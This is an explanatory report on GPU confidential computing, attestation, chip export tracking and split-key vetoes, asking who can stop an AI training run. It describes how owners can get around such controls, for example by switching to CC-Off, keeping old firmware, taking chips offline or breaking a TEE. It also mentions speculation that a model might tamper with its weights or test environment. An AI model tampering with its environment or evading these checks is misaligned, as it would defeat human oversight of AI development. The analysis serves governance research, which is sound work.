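The 1 stands for "ready". Nvidia's *Device Commands* describes the equivalent function for programmers, which takes a single input called `isAcceptingWork`. Neither the command nor the function accepts a token, signature or other proof that the GPU passed attestation. Google Cloud tells customers to run the command after every reboot. The preceding step in the instructions confirms that CC mode is on, without using an attestation report.

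The GPU therefore almost certainly does not check the verdict. The verdict comes from a program or service outside the chip, and the documented commands give the GPU no way to receive it. An experiment that made a GPU ready after a failed report would settle the matter.

CENSUS found that the GPU accepts no work until someone sets its ready state, and called this a practical safeguard. It also noted that the state has no technical definition and does not appear in the attestation report. An outsider who reads the report therefore can't tell whether the GPU is accepting work.

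The white paper is best read as describing the intended order. A tenant can write software that enforces this order, and Nvidia supplies some. In Nvidia's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata*, a script inside the virtual machine runs the local verifier before any of the tenant's programs start. The tenant's administrators installed that script and can remove it. An owner who doesn't want this check can also leave the GPU in CC-Off mode, where the ready state does not apply.

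### Session keys come first

Sources also differ on whether the driver and the GPU agree on their session keys before or after attestation. Edgeless Systems, which sells confidential computing software, says the verifier approves the GPU and then sets up the shared key. Nertney's 2023 paper mentions both steps but doesn't make their order clear.

According to the better evidence, the key exchange comes before attestation. Nertney and Mandakolathur's later paper lists the key exchange as step 5, attestation as step 6 and running CUDA programs as step 7. Gu and colleagues, who logged the driver's activity, also place the exchange in the GPU's startup, before the user's verifier requests a report. Nvidia gives the same order in a blog post on the H100, where the driver sets up the session and the tenant's attestation service then gathers the measurements. Edgeless Systems may be describing the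 protocol only in general terms.

The encrypted channel opens before the report is checked, so if the report fails, the hospital has to deliberately hold back its data.

### One failed report, two readers

A report can fail for many reasons, and few of them involve an attack. Nertney gives the messages that Nvidia's service returns when it cannot complete a check:

| Message | Cause |
|---|---|
| "Evidence is not valid" | Nvidia has revoked a certificate in the GPU's chain |
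| "Invalid Signature" | The service could not verify the signature on the report |
| "Unsupported Driver Version" | The service could not get reference values for the driver |
| "RIM Bundle is revoked" | Nvidia has revoked the certificate behind the reference values |
| "Internal Server Error" | The service had a problem of its own, and the user should try again |

Suppose the hospital's report passes all of these checks, but one of the 64 records does not match its reference value. The certificates are in order, so the GPU is genuine. The signature and nonce are valid, so the report is authentic and new. But some part of the firmware or configuration differs from what Nvidia expects, so the token comes back with the measurements marked "fail".

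The hospital's software reads in the token that attestation failed, so it does not set the GPU to ready or send it the patient records or the model. The hospital has lost a few minutes but exposed no secrets, and it can ask the cloud company for another GPU or an explanation. It could also automate the decision by leaving the model's decryption key with a server that releases the key only after a good report.

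The hospital can ignore the result. If its engineers recognize the mismatch and consider it harmless, an administrator can run the command above and continue. The cloud company can also switch CC mode off and rent the card to a customer who never asks for attestation reports.

Now suppose a law requires the cloud company to send the health regulator a daily report from every GPU, each with a nonce the regulator has chosen. The regulator runs the same checks, finds the same mismatch, and learns that a particular chip is in an unexpected state. Unlike the hospital, it has no data to withhold, and the GPU keeps running whatever it was running. The regulator can demand an explanation, impose a fine or send inspectors, but these all depend on the law and the company's cooperation.

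If no report arrives, the regulator learns even less. The GPU might be broken, unplugged, or running work that the company does not want to disclose.

A passing report wouldn't settle the regulator's original concern about the hospital's model either, because a genuine H100 with the correct firmware and CC mode on will pass every check while running that model.

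## Who can stop a run on these chips today?

The health regulator in the last example has a report from every GPU, but can act on it only through other people. Who those people are depends on who owns the machines and on what stopping a run means. To *read* a run is to see its data, code or model, and to *alter* it is to change them. To *interrupt* a run is to end it after it has started. To *forbid* a run is to keep it from running at all, even if the people who hold the chips want to run it.

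The table shows who has these powers over a run on an H100 or a B200. "By order" means the power depends on someone else obeying.

| Party | Read | Alter | Interrupt | Forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator, CC mode on | No | No | Yes | Only on its own machines |
| Cloud operator, CC mode off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only on its own machines |
| Tenant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only its own jobs |
| Owner running its own model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
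| Nvidia | No | Only through new firmware that somebody has to install | No | No, except for unsigned firmware |
| Government with legal power over the others | By order | By order | By order | By order |
| Outside authority without legal power | No | No | No | No |

### The cloud company and its tenant

The cloud company can interrupt the hospital's model by cutting the power, and its technicians can do this without entering the room. The baseboard management controller has its own network connection, and Nertney and Mandakolathur list power control among the things a technician can do through it.

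But the hospital can take its work elsewhere. Long training jobs normally save checkpoints, which are copies of the model partway through training, so that a crash doesn't erase weeks of work. A tenant that keeps an encrypted checkpoint outside the cloud company's reach can rent GPUs from a competitor and resume from that checkpoint, losing perhaps a few hours or days of work.

In CC mode, an interruption can also stop more than its target. Say the hospital runs the model the regulator objects to in the same confidential virtual machine as a model that reads X-rays. On an ordinary server, an administrator could look inside the virtual machine and stop only the first model. In CC mode, the administrator can't see inside and has to stop both or neither.

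CC mode also reduces what a cloud company could report to the authorities, because its technicians can no longer see the GPU's performance counters or most other readings. The company still knows who paid, how many GPUs they rented and for how long, and roughly how much electricity and network traffic they used.

Those records are enough to put a ceiling on the size of a run:

operations ≤ number of GPUs × seconds × peak operations per second

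An H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A customer who rents 1,000 of them for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds, can do at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations at that precision. If a law required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the cloud company could rule this customer out without seeing the customer's data. A customer who rents 20,000 GPUs for 90 days could do up to about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold, but the company could not tell from its records whether that customer had trained one very large model, trained forty smaller ones or spent the whole time running a chatbot.

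How much evidence an authority loses depends on how closely the cloud company would otherwise have looked. Contracts and privacy laws often discourage it from examining customers' data. Nertney and Mandakolathur cite privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR and the US health records law, HIPAA, as a reason to adopt confidential computing. The hospital might therefore turn CC mode on to satisfy a privacy regulator and leave the health regulator with less evidence.

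Large training runs are probably less affected for now. CC mode slows data transfer between servers, so a customer training across hundreds of servers has a good reason to leave it off.

The tenant controls its own job completely, but it has no say over what the cloud company does with the GPU afterward.

### An owner that runs its own model

Now suppose that an AI company buys 2,000 H100s, puts them in its own building and starts training a model that a group of states considers dangerous. The company is owner, operator and tenant at once. It has no cloud operator to keep out, so it leaves the GPUs in CC-Off. Starting the run takes three steps:

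1. Each GPU checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware.
2. The driver loads the remaining firmware, and the GPU checks that signature too.
3. The training software starts and sends work to the GPUs.

The GPUs check signatures inside the chip, so they don't need an internet connection or contact with Nvidia or any government. In CC-Off, nobody has to request an attestation report or set a ready state either. No startup step requires the states' consent.

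The states could try to require the company to keep CC mode on, but the company's administrators could still turn it off with a reset. Even if they obeyed, the requirement would achieve little, because the company would control the confidential virtual machine, choose the program and set the GPUs to ready. CC mode would hide the training run from everyone except the company.

The owner can also use CC-Off to avoid schemes that attach consequences to attestation. If a failed report made a GPU unusable in CC mode, an owner who expected to fail would turn CC mode off.

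### Nvidia's power over firmware

Nvidia has more influence inside the chip than any other outsider. The GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so the AI company can't substitute its own. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the hardware also prevents anyone from changing the firmware after it loads, until the next reset.

This lets Nvidia control which firmware the owner can install, but not disable firmware that is already installed. If Nvidia wanted to stop the AI company's run, it could refuse to supply new firmware. The company would miss security fixes and might be unable to use newer software. But the firmware it already has carries a valid signature, and Nvidia's published account of the startup includes no step in which the GPU checks an expiry date or contacts Nvidia to confirm that the signature is still valid. The GPUs would therefore almost certainly continue to start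 as usual.

Nvidia could also sign a new version that contains a restriction. Somebody would have to install it, and an owner who knew about the restriction could keep the old version. An owner who installed it by mistake might have trouble going back, since Nvidia already blocks or declines to support some downgrades. Nvidia could more easily restrict chips it has not sold yet, because it could install the restriction at the factory, as proposals for firmware-based licensing describe.

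### What revoking a certificate does

Nvidia can also revoke the certificate that identifies a GPU as genuine. This changes the certificate's status in Nvidia's online service, but the GPU keeps its private key and firmware and can still compute. The revocation affects a run only if a verifier checks the status and somebody acts on the result.

In CC mode, Nvidia can prevent a run from starting by revoking the certificate, because attestation then fails and the hospital's software withholds the model. The hospital's administrators could still override the failure, as they could with any other failed report. A model already running when Nvidia revoked the certificate would keep running unless the hospital's software attested the GPU again and acted on the failure.

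In CC-Off mode, revocation should not affect the computation. An ordinary run does not require an attestation report, so no verifier looks up the certificate. If someone requested a report from the GPU, the check would fail, but the run would continue.

These conclusions follow from where the checks take place. A test on a GPU with a revoked certificate would confirm them. If the GPU itself enforced the attestation result, revocation would be a real barrier in CC mode, but the owner could still switch to CC-Off.

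| Nvidia's action | GPU in CC mode | GPU in CC-Off |
|---|---|---|
| Stops supplying new firmware | Existing firmware keeps working | Existing firmware keeps working |
| Signs firmware with a restriction | Takes effect only if somebody installs it | Takes effect only if somebody installs it |
| Revokes the GPU's certificate | Attestation fails, and the tenant decides whether to go on | No effect on computing |
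| Revokes the certificate behind the firmware's reference values | Attestation fails for GPUs with that firmware | No effect on computing |

Nvidia could also revoke the certificate for the whole GPU model, which is higher in the chain, and every H100 would then fail attestation at once. Hospitals and banks that require a passing attestation report would lose their service, while an AI company training in CC-Off mode would probably be unaffected.

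Revocation is more effective when the machine itself stores the list of revoked certificates, as a server with secure boot does. Nvidia does not describe a similar list inside the GPU that would stop an individual card from computing.

Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators claimed Nvidia could disable its chips remotely. The regulators cited only unnamed US experts, and Nvidia denies having a kill switch.

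### What a government can order

A government can stop a run if it has legal power over somebody who can stop it. It can order the hospital, the cloud company or the AI company to shut the run down, whether or not CC mode is on.

Courts may issue similar orders. Advocacy groups have sued five AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to make them stop development, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the groups won, company managers who disobeyed the order would face penalties, but the GPUs would still accept their work.

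Such orders may not reach a foreign owner, but the United States can still control the sale of American chips and some of the ways foreign companies use them. The Commerce Department's new remote access rules cover customers who use restricted chips through overseas data centers instead of importing them, and Nvidia said in November 2026 that it was applying these rules worldwide. Congress is also considering the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

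A sales ban keeps a buyer from getting more chips, but it doesn't affect the ones already installed. Smugglers also get tens of thousands of chips past the controls each year, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces the controls, has to trace the chips through companies in many countries. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as so limited that stopping the smuggling has been almost impossible.

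Nvidia disputes the scale of the problem. In October 2026 it told *MIT Technology Review* that governments and journalists had found "insignificant diversion", and that the amount was tiny compared with the computing power China already had.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the main proposal before Congress for tracking chips after export. It goes back to a plan by Rep. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster wanted to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from booting. His plan would have given the Commerce Department six months to write the rules.

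Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, 2025, and Foster and three other representatives introduced a House version six days later. The bill focuses on tracking chips. A July 2025 draft (US House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have the Secretary of Commerce issue standards for "chip security mechanisms". The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a later version in March 2026.

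*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the central requirement of the bill's March version. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for every covered chip that a company exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip to a forbidden destination. The requirement would apply "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect.

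The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the Commerce Department would decide which kinds to accept. These are the main options under discussion:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | An auditor visits the approved site and counts the chips | The owner may be able to move chips before or after the visit |
| Company attestation | The company declares where its chips are | It depends on the company's honesty |
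| Location ping | The GPU signals its location when it comes online | The owner can keep the GPU offline |

A company attestation is a statement by people, unlike the signed reports that GPUs produce. *MIT Technology Review* considers pings the hardest of the three methods to get around. It also cites a September 2026 publication by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which found that pings would be the most cost-effective.

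Rehman, who notes that she has no legal training, criticizes the bill for calling the inspections "periodic". An owner who can guess the date of the next inspection can have the right number of chips in place that day. She also thinks a year is too long to wait, given how fast AI is advancing, and suspects that lobbying lengthened the deadlines in the original bill.

According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, companies would also have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip moved or turned up somewhere other than the place named in its export license. The department could then investigate, refuse further licenses or refer the case to prosecutors.

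*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that the bill puts off stronger measures, such as slowing a chip down, until after a feasibility study and a review. The draft CSIS examined does not specify what happens to users who fake a location signal, or how to verify location if somebody has broken the trusted execution environment.

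The bill has two further limits as a tool against a dangerous training run. The security requirement covers only chips abroad, so the AI company in the example could avoid it by keeping its GPUs in the United States. The requirement also concerns only a chip's location, so a GPU in an approved data center in an approved country would comply whatever it was computing.

### Is tracking feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

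Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's position in an interview *MIT Technology Review* published on November 12, which Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026) summarizes. According to Foster, when technical safeguards came up in private discussions, Nvidia's representatives said "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this, so the only source for the account is Foster, a lawmaker who cosponsored the bill.

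Other evidence makes the account plausible. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software for verifying location was "technically feasible to develop". The Fund also says that working prototypes exist on H100s.

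The industry's objection and Nvidia's reported answer may both be fair. A method can work on a few H100s and still fail often enough to cause trouble across a million GPUs behind many different networks and firewalls. Trade associations want proof that the method works at a global scale before the requirement takes effect. The Action Fund replies that nobody can supply such proof while the industry opposes deployment. The bill allows a year for preparation, which would leave some time for testing, and its wording lets the Commerce Department avoid techniques that prove impractical.

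### Where the bill stands

Supporters have tried to pass the measure as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* a move in July to add three export-control measures aimed at China. In November, *MIT Technology Review* listed the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version.

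On December 3, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, approved attaching three chip-export bills to the defense package. Faisal reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that Scott's approval was the last one needed. The Chip Security Act is very likely one of the three. As of December 5, the act was not law, and negotiators could still have changed the March text.

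### How a chip can prove where it is

A location check can use the time a message takes to travel. In one simple design, a server in a known place sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU signs the nonce with its private key and returns it, and the server measures the total delay t. Since no signal travels faster than light, at speed c, the server knows that

distance to the GPU ≤ c × t / 2

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid answer after a round trip of 4 milliseconds, the GPU is at most 600 kilometers away, so it can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers away. A slow network lengthens the delay and makes the result less precise. An owner can easily add delay but can't make the signal travel faster than light, so to make a distant GPU look nearby, the owner would have to copy its private key to a machine near the server or get around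 the signature some other way.

Real networks are slower than this and rarely run in straight lines. The best achievable accuracy is about 20 miles, according to a CSET estimate cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That should be enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to distinguish between two neighboring data centers.

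### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can indicate which country a chip is in. It announced the tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor the performance of their GPUs across several data centers. Nvidia confirmed the location capability to Reuters at the time, but would not elaborate on whether the tool could help prevent smuggling.

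By late 2026 Nvidia was presenting Fleet Intelligence as a tool against smuggling. On November 30 it announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, to use the tool. Fleet Intelligence lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS. Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, which is a small fraction of those it has sold, and gave no date for the new requirement.

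A Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement also fits Foster's story, published less than three weeks earlier. If Nvidia can require location checks from foreign neoclouds, at least some of the Chip Security Act's requirements are feasible.

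A neocloud in Malaysia might use Fleet Intelligence on all 1,000 of its B200s, then sell 200 to a buyer in China who installs them without the tool. The next day's records would show 800 GPUs in Malaysia and nothing from the other 200. An auditor might suspect smuggling, a power failure or a network fault, and would have to send somebody to find out. If the buyer had carelessly left the tool running, the records might show the GPUs in China. In either case, the 200 GPUs would keep working for the buyer.

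Nvidia could still use the records as grounds to stop selling to the neocloud, and the Commerce Department could use them to seek penalties. The risk of losing future supplies may deter a company that wants to stay in business, but a buyer that already has enough chips for one training run has less to lose.

Nvidia does not present Fleet Intelligence as a way to switch chips off. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that the tool helps to "detect and prevent chip smuggling", but that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang 2026). Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips are still there, which suggests that software alone cannot confirm it.

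Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that in 2027 he would introduce a bill that goes further than tracking. It would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and a check that the license is valid before the chip can connect.

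## Can outsiders refuse a run by withholding a decryption key?

An outsider can stop some runs by withholding a decryption key, and this is the only real veto that confidential computing supports. If a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, exist only in encrypted form, nobody can run the model without the key. The keyholder can refuse to release it until an attestation report shows which machine and software will receive it.

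Nvidia built GPU confidential computing for commercial use. Its 2023 *Protecting Sensitive Data and AI Models with Confidential Computing* presented the H100 as a way to protect models that software companies install in customers' data centers. The GPU still has to work on decrypted weights because, as Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference, methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet practical at the scale and speed AI needs. So whoever releases the key has to trust the environment that receives it.

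### How a cloud service releases a key

Microsoft documents the procedure for confidential virtual machines (CVMs) on AMD processors in its Azure cloud. Suppose a developer licenses a diagnostic model to the hospital and keeps the key in Azure Key Vault, a service that stores keys in tamper-resistant hardware.

1. The developer creates the key, marks it exportable and attaches a release policy, which lists the conditions for handing it over.
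2. The developer gives the hospital's CVM permission to request the key's release.
3. The CVM gets a report from the processor and sends it to Microsoft's attestation service.
4. The service checks the report and returns a signed token. The token describes the CVM and includes a public key whose private half stays inside it.
5. The CVM sends the token to Key Vault, which compares it with the release policy.
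6. If the token satisfies the policy, Key Vault encrypts the model's key with the CVM's public key and sends it back. If not, Key Vault keeps the key.
7. The CVM decrypts the key and uses it to unlock the weights.

The cloud company's administrators can copy the message in step 6, but they lack the private key that opens it.

The policy determines how much control the veto gives. Microsoft's sample requires a genuine AMD processor with memory protection and a CVM that complies with Azure's rules, but it doesn't specify which program may run. A developer who copied the sample would release the key to any compliant CVM with the right permission, even if its software then published the weights. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* gives a stricter example, in which a data owner writes a program and releases the key only to that program.

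Microsoft's token is valid for eight hours, so a CVM that passed the check once could keep using the same token for that long. The sample script also doesn't supply a nonce. Nvidia's *Required Capabilities* calls for a fresh nonce before each key release and for the system to withhold the key if anything fails to match. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* extends the check to the GPU, the program and the rules under which the program runs.

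In the Azure example, Microsoft runs the cloud, the attestation service and the vault. An outside authority might want to use its own attestation service, but Microsoft's pages are inconsistent about whether it can. *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* rules it out, while *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* allows other services that issue tokens in the expected format. Google Cloud's *Split-trust Encryption Tool* reduces dependence on one company in another way, by dividing a key between two key services, one of them outside Google, so that neither can decrypt the data alone.

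### A key split among five holders

Now suppose the developer divides the diagnostic model's decryption key into shares held by five parties: itself, the hospital, the health regulator, a testing laboratory and a patients' association. Any three can combine their shares to unlock the model.

The usual method is Shamir's secret sharing, which *TeeDAO* (2026), a design for sharing control over several makers' TEEs, uses as a building block. For a three-of-five split, a program hides the key K in a curve with two random coefficients, a and b:

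f(x) = K + ax + bx² (mod p)

Here p is a prime number larger than any possible key. Holder 1 receives f(1), holder 2 receives f(2), and so on. With K = 7, a = 3, b = 2 and p = 31, the five shares are 12, 21, 3, 20 and 10. Three points fix a curve of this kind, so holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key:

K = (3 × 12) − (3 × 21) + 3 = −24 = 7 (mod 31)

Two holders learn nothing about the key from their shares, because for each of the 31 possible keys, exactly one such curve passes through that key and their two shares. A real 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

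The TEE itself has to combine the shares, because anyone else who collects three of them has the key. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens et al., 2026) describes a system that works this way. When somebody disputes an AI model's answer, a verifier starts a TEE, and the holders release their shares only after checking its attestation. The TEE rebuilds the key, decrypts the original request and runs the model again. EigenAI uses this method to protect users' data, but the same method could protect model weights.

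On Monday the hospital starts its CVM on a rented H100. Each holder sends a nonce and checks the reports from the CPU and the GPU. The developer, the hospital and the regulator accept the reports, and each encrypts its share with the CVM's public key. The CVM rebuilds the model's key, decrypts the weights and starts serving doctors. The laboratory and the association haven't answered, but the CVM doesn't need their shares.

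On Wednesday the regulator, the laboratory and the association conclude from new test results that the model is dangerous. The model keeps running because the CVM already has the key, and the regulator can't take back its share.

On Friday the server restarts for a security update, which wipes the key and the weights from memory. The CVM requests the shares again. The developer and the hospital send theirs, but the other three decline. Two shares are not enough, so the weights stay encrypted. The GPU still works normally, and the hospital can use it for another model.

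The number of refusals needed to block a startup is

n − k + 1 = 5 − 3 + 1 = 3

The regulator therefore has no veto of its own. To get one, it would need a separate key, with the weights encrypted under both.

Companies already protect passwords and other secrets in a similar way. HashiCorp's Vault, a program that stores them, splits its main key into five shares by default and needs three to open, according to KodeKloud's *Unsealing with Key Shards*. One administrator can "seal" a running Vault, which discards the key from memory, and opening it requires three shares again. HashiCorp warns that collecting shares by hand makes automation difficult and recommends an automatic method for most users. The five holders would face the same difficulty if the model ran on hundreds of servers that restarted often. They would probably let software release their shares under a fixed policy, and a holder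 who changed its mind would have to change the policy before the next restart.

The holders could send a seal command to stop the model on Wednesday, but the cloud company could block it. A timer would work better. The holders could release their shares only to a program that erases the key and the weights after 24 hours unless three of them approve again. If the hospital removed the timer, the program's measurement would change, and the holders would refuse to release their shares to it. The timer would need a clock that the cloud company can't slow down or turn back.

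### Where the veto runs out

The key holders control only the encrypted copy. If the developer kept an unencrypted backup, the hospital could load it onto a GPU in CC-Off mode, which requires neither a key nor an attestation report. A thief who took a copy before the encryption could do the same. The developer can promise to delete every other copy but can't prove it, because an attestation report describes one machine and doesn't cover copies stored elsewhere.

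Splitting the key also requires trusting the holders not to misuse their shares. Any laptop can combine the shares, so three holders who obtained the encrypted file could unlock it outside the TEE. Whoever generated the key could have kept a copy. The holders can reduce this risk by having an attested program generate the key, split it and delete the original.

A single break-in at the trusted execution environment (TEE) would permanently end the key holders' veto, because the intruder would have unencrypted weights that no key holder could take back. Nvidia's 2026 guide excludes some threats, including physical attacks and a dishonest or hacked administrator of the key-release service.

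| What the owner wants to run | Can the holders stop it by refusing? |
|---|---|
| The encrypted model, at startup or after a restart | Yes, if three refuse |
| The encrypted model, already running | Only if its program requires renewed approval |
| An unencrypted copy of the same model | No |
| A different model that anyone can download | No |
| A model that the owner trained itself | No |

The last row matters most for the states that want to stop the AI company with 2,000 H100s. A new model's weights start as random numbers in the company's own GPUs and are adjusted during training, so the company never needs a key from anyone else. Outsiders could withhold training data instead. This might stop a model that depends on hospital records, but it would hardly slow a company that trains on public web pages.

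The company could agree to train inside a TEE, using an approved program that encrypts every checkpoint under a split key. Outsiders would then have a veto over the finished model, because no unencrypted copy would ever have left the TEE. But the company would have to agree to this before training began, and outsiders could not force it to, because it could run the GPUs in CC-Off mode instead.

### Shared approval in practice

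The closest real deployment is a test that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the problem it addresses. Outside testers don't want to show Google their questions, because the questions could end up in a model's training data, and Google doesn't want to hand over its weights.

For the test reported in *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an H100 with confidential computing in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, supplied unused questions from a safety benchmark on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Google and AVERI each checked the attestation and sent their material through encrypted connections. Under the procedure, each side reviews the other's code, and the TEE runs the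 code only after both approve. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions.

Both sides therefore had to consent before the weights could process the questions. Google streamed the weights into the TEE and didn't split a decryption key. The party that launches the TEE can also switch it off. AVERI could have refused to take part, but that would have stopped only the test, since Google has the weights on its own servers.

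AVERI also had to trust Google more than the design intended. It accepted that it couldn't inspect everything, because parts of Gemini's software were too hard to rewrite with open-source components. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. Even so, the pilot went well beyond a 2024 trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset. According to Trask and colleagues, the main obstacle now is the time that legal agreements and code review take, rather than computing speed.

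Trask and colleagues also speculate that if a model tampered with its weights or its test environment, the attestation would no longer match and the machine would halt at once. Attestation alone wouldn't halt the machine, because some program would have to act on the mismatch.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (November 2026) describes a research system that requires two parties to approve each session. It protects adapters, small sets of extra weights that customize a larger model. The adapter's owner and the client check the TEE separately, and each signs an approval tied to that session and program. The TEE accepts the adapter's key only after the owner signs, and responds to the client only after the client signs.

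Some AI companies also require two people to approve access to weights. Anthropic included such a rule in the security measures it announced in May 2025. Both people act for the company, so the rule guards against a thief or a rogue employee and gives outsiders no say. No AI company appears to have given outside parties a split key to its most capable model.

### Films and other people's computers

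Film studios have a similar veto through digital rights management (DRM). A streaming service sends an encrypted film and gives the content key only to approved players. It can block playback of the film by withholding the key, but it can't stop the same television from showing a home video. Once someone has made an unprotected copy of the film, anyone can watch it without the key.

Rohlf (2024) calls proposals for hardware limits on AI chips "conceptually very similar" to DRM. The comparison fits encrypted weights better than it fits a ban on training. A studio can refuse to let someone play a film because it made the film and controls the key, but a regulator that wants to stop a company's training run has nothing the company needs.

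Weights may be easier to protect than films. A film has to appear on a screen, where a camera can record it, but weights can stay inside the TEE while only the answers leave. A studio also releases keys to players in millions of homes, while a developer might release them to only a few data centers. But a state with an excellent laboratory could own one of those data centers, and it would need to break the protection only once to get the weights.

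### The dispute over Owner Override

People argued about the same veto in the early 2000s, when the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, and Microsoft wanted to add security hardware to personal computers. The hardware would isolate programs from one another, protect stored keys and let a computer prove to others which software it was running. Schoen's *Trusted Computing* (2003) set out the objections of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

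Schoen thought most of the hardware was useful and explained that, contrary to a common fear, it would not block unapproved programs. Schoen objected to remote attestation, calling it the "linchpin" of DRM. A publisher that can't tell which software you use can't be sure the software will enforce its rules. Reliable attestation lets the publisher send a file only to a program that obeys the publisher. Schoen wrote that "in effect, you, the computer owner, are treated as an adversary."

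The paper also described some banks that required Microsoft's browser. Customers could set another browser to impersonate it, but attestation would expose this. Another example, which Schoen credited to the cryptographer Lucky Green, was a program that accepts a list of banned documents from some authority and refuses to display them, whatever the computer's owner wants.

Some developers of trusted computing replied that attestation was voluntary, since an owner could decline to provide a report or turn off the security chip. Schoen answered that people would have little choice if their bank or employer demanded a report.

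EFF's solution was Owner Override, which Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) had described at an early stage. It would let an owner sitting at the computer make it sign any report the owner chose, even a false one. A virus couldn't do this, so attestation would still reveal changes that the owner didn't know about, but it would no longer reveal changes that the owner had made deliberately.

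Schoen conceded that this would rule out some useful applications. Game companies couldn't use attestation to catch cheats, and researchers couldn't rely on it when they sent calculations to strangers' computers. Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* nevertheless welcomed the proposal as a small change that would remove most of the technology's downside. A contributor to a debate at Stanford CIS (2003) couldn't decide between the proposal and a legal alternative, which would keep attestation accurate and regulate its misuse. Schoen reported in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies in the Trusted Computing Group had so far resisted his proposal.

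Nvidia's GPUs follow the design that EFF opposed. The owner can turn confidential computing off, but can't order the GPU to sign a false report. The veto over encrypted weights depends on that restriction. With Owner Override, a cloud company could make an ordinary server look like an approved TEE, collect three shares and copy the model. Owner Override would change nothing for the AI company that trains its own model in CC-Off.

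## What would a chip need in order to refuse to work without outside approval?

The AI company with 2,000 H100s can train its model because its GPUs start work without anyone's approval. To change that, a chip designer would have to build in a lock that keeps the chip from working until an outside authority approves, and that the company can't remove. Nvidia's GPUs already contain some parts that would be useful for such a lock, including signed firmware and a key fused into the chip, but Nvidia arranged them to keep out a different attacker.

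### The owner becomes the attacker

Chip security has mostly protected users' secrets, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). But a mechanism that enforces a rule on users has to treat them as possible attackers, which changes every item on Nvidia's threat list.

| | Confidential computing | A lock that outsiders control |
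|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The operator, or anyone who breaks into the host | The owner, with its own engineers and its own building |
| Software attack | The operator copies the tenant's memory | The owner writes a program that avoids the check |
| Software rollback | The operator reinstalls firmware with a known hole | The owner reinstalls firmware from before the lock existed |
| Replay | Somebody resends an encrypted message | The owner reuses an old approval |
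| Basic physical attack | A technician records traffic between CPU and GPU | The owner tampers with the wires that measure how much the chip has worked |
| Sophisticated physical attack | Out of scope | In scope, because the owner can take the chip to a laboratory |
| Stopping the work | Out of scope | The purpose of the lock |
| Off setting | The owner can choose CC-Off | None |

The lock doesn't need to keep the company's work secret, because a spy could read every weight in the GPU's memory without helping the company get around the lock. An owner cutting the power is no longer an attack either, because that stops the run, which is what the states wanted.

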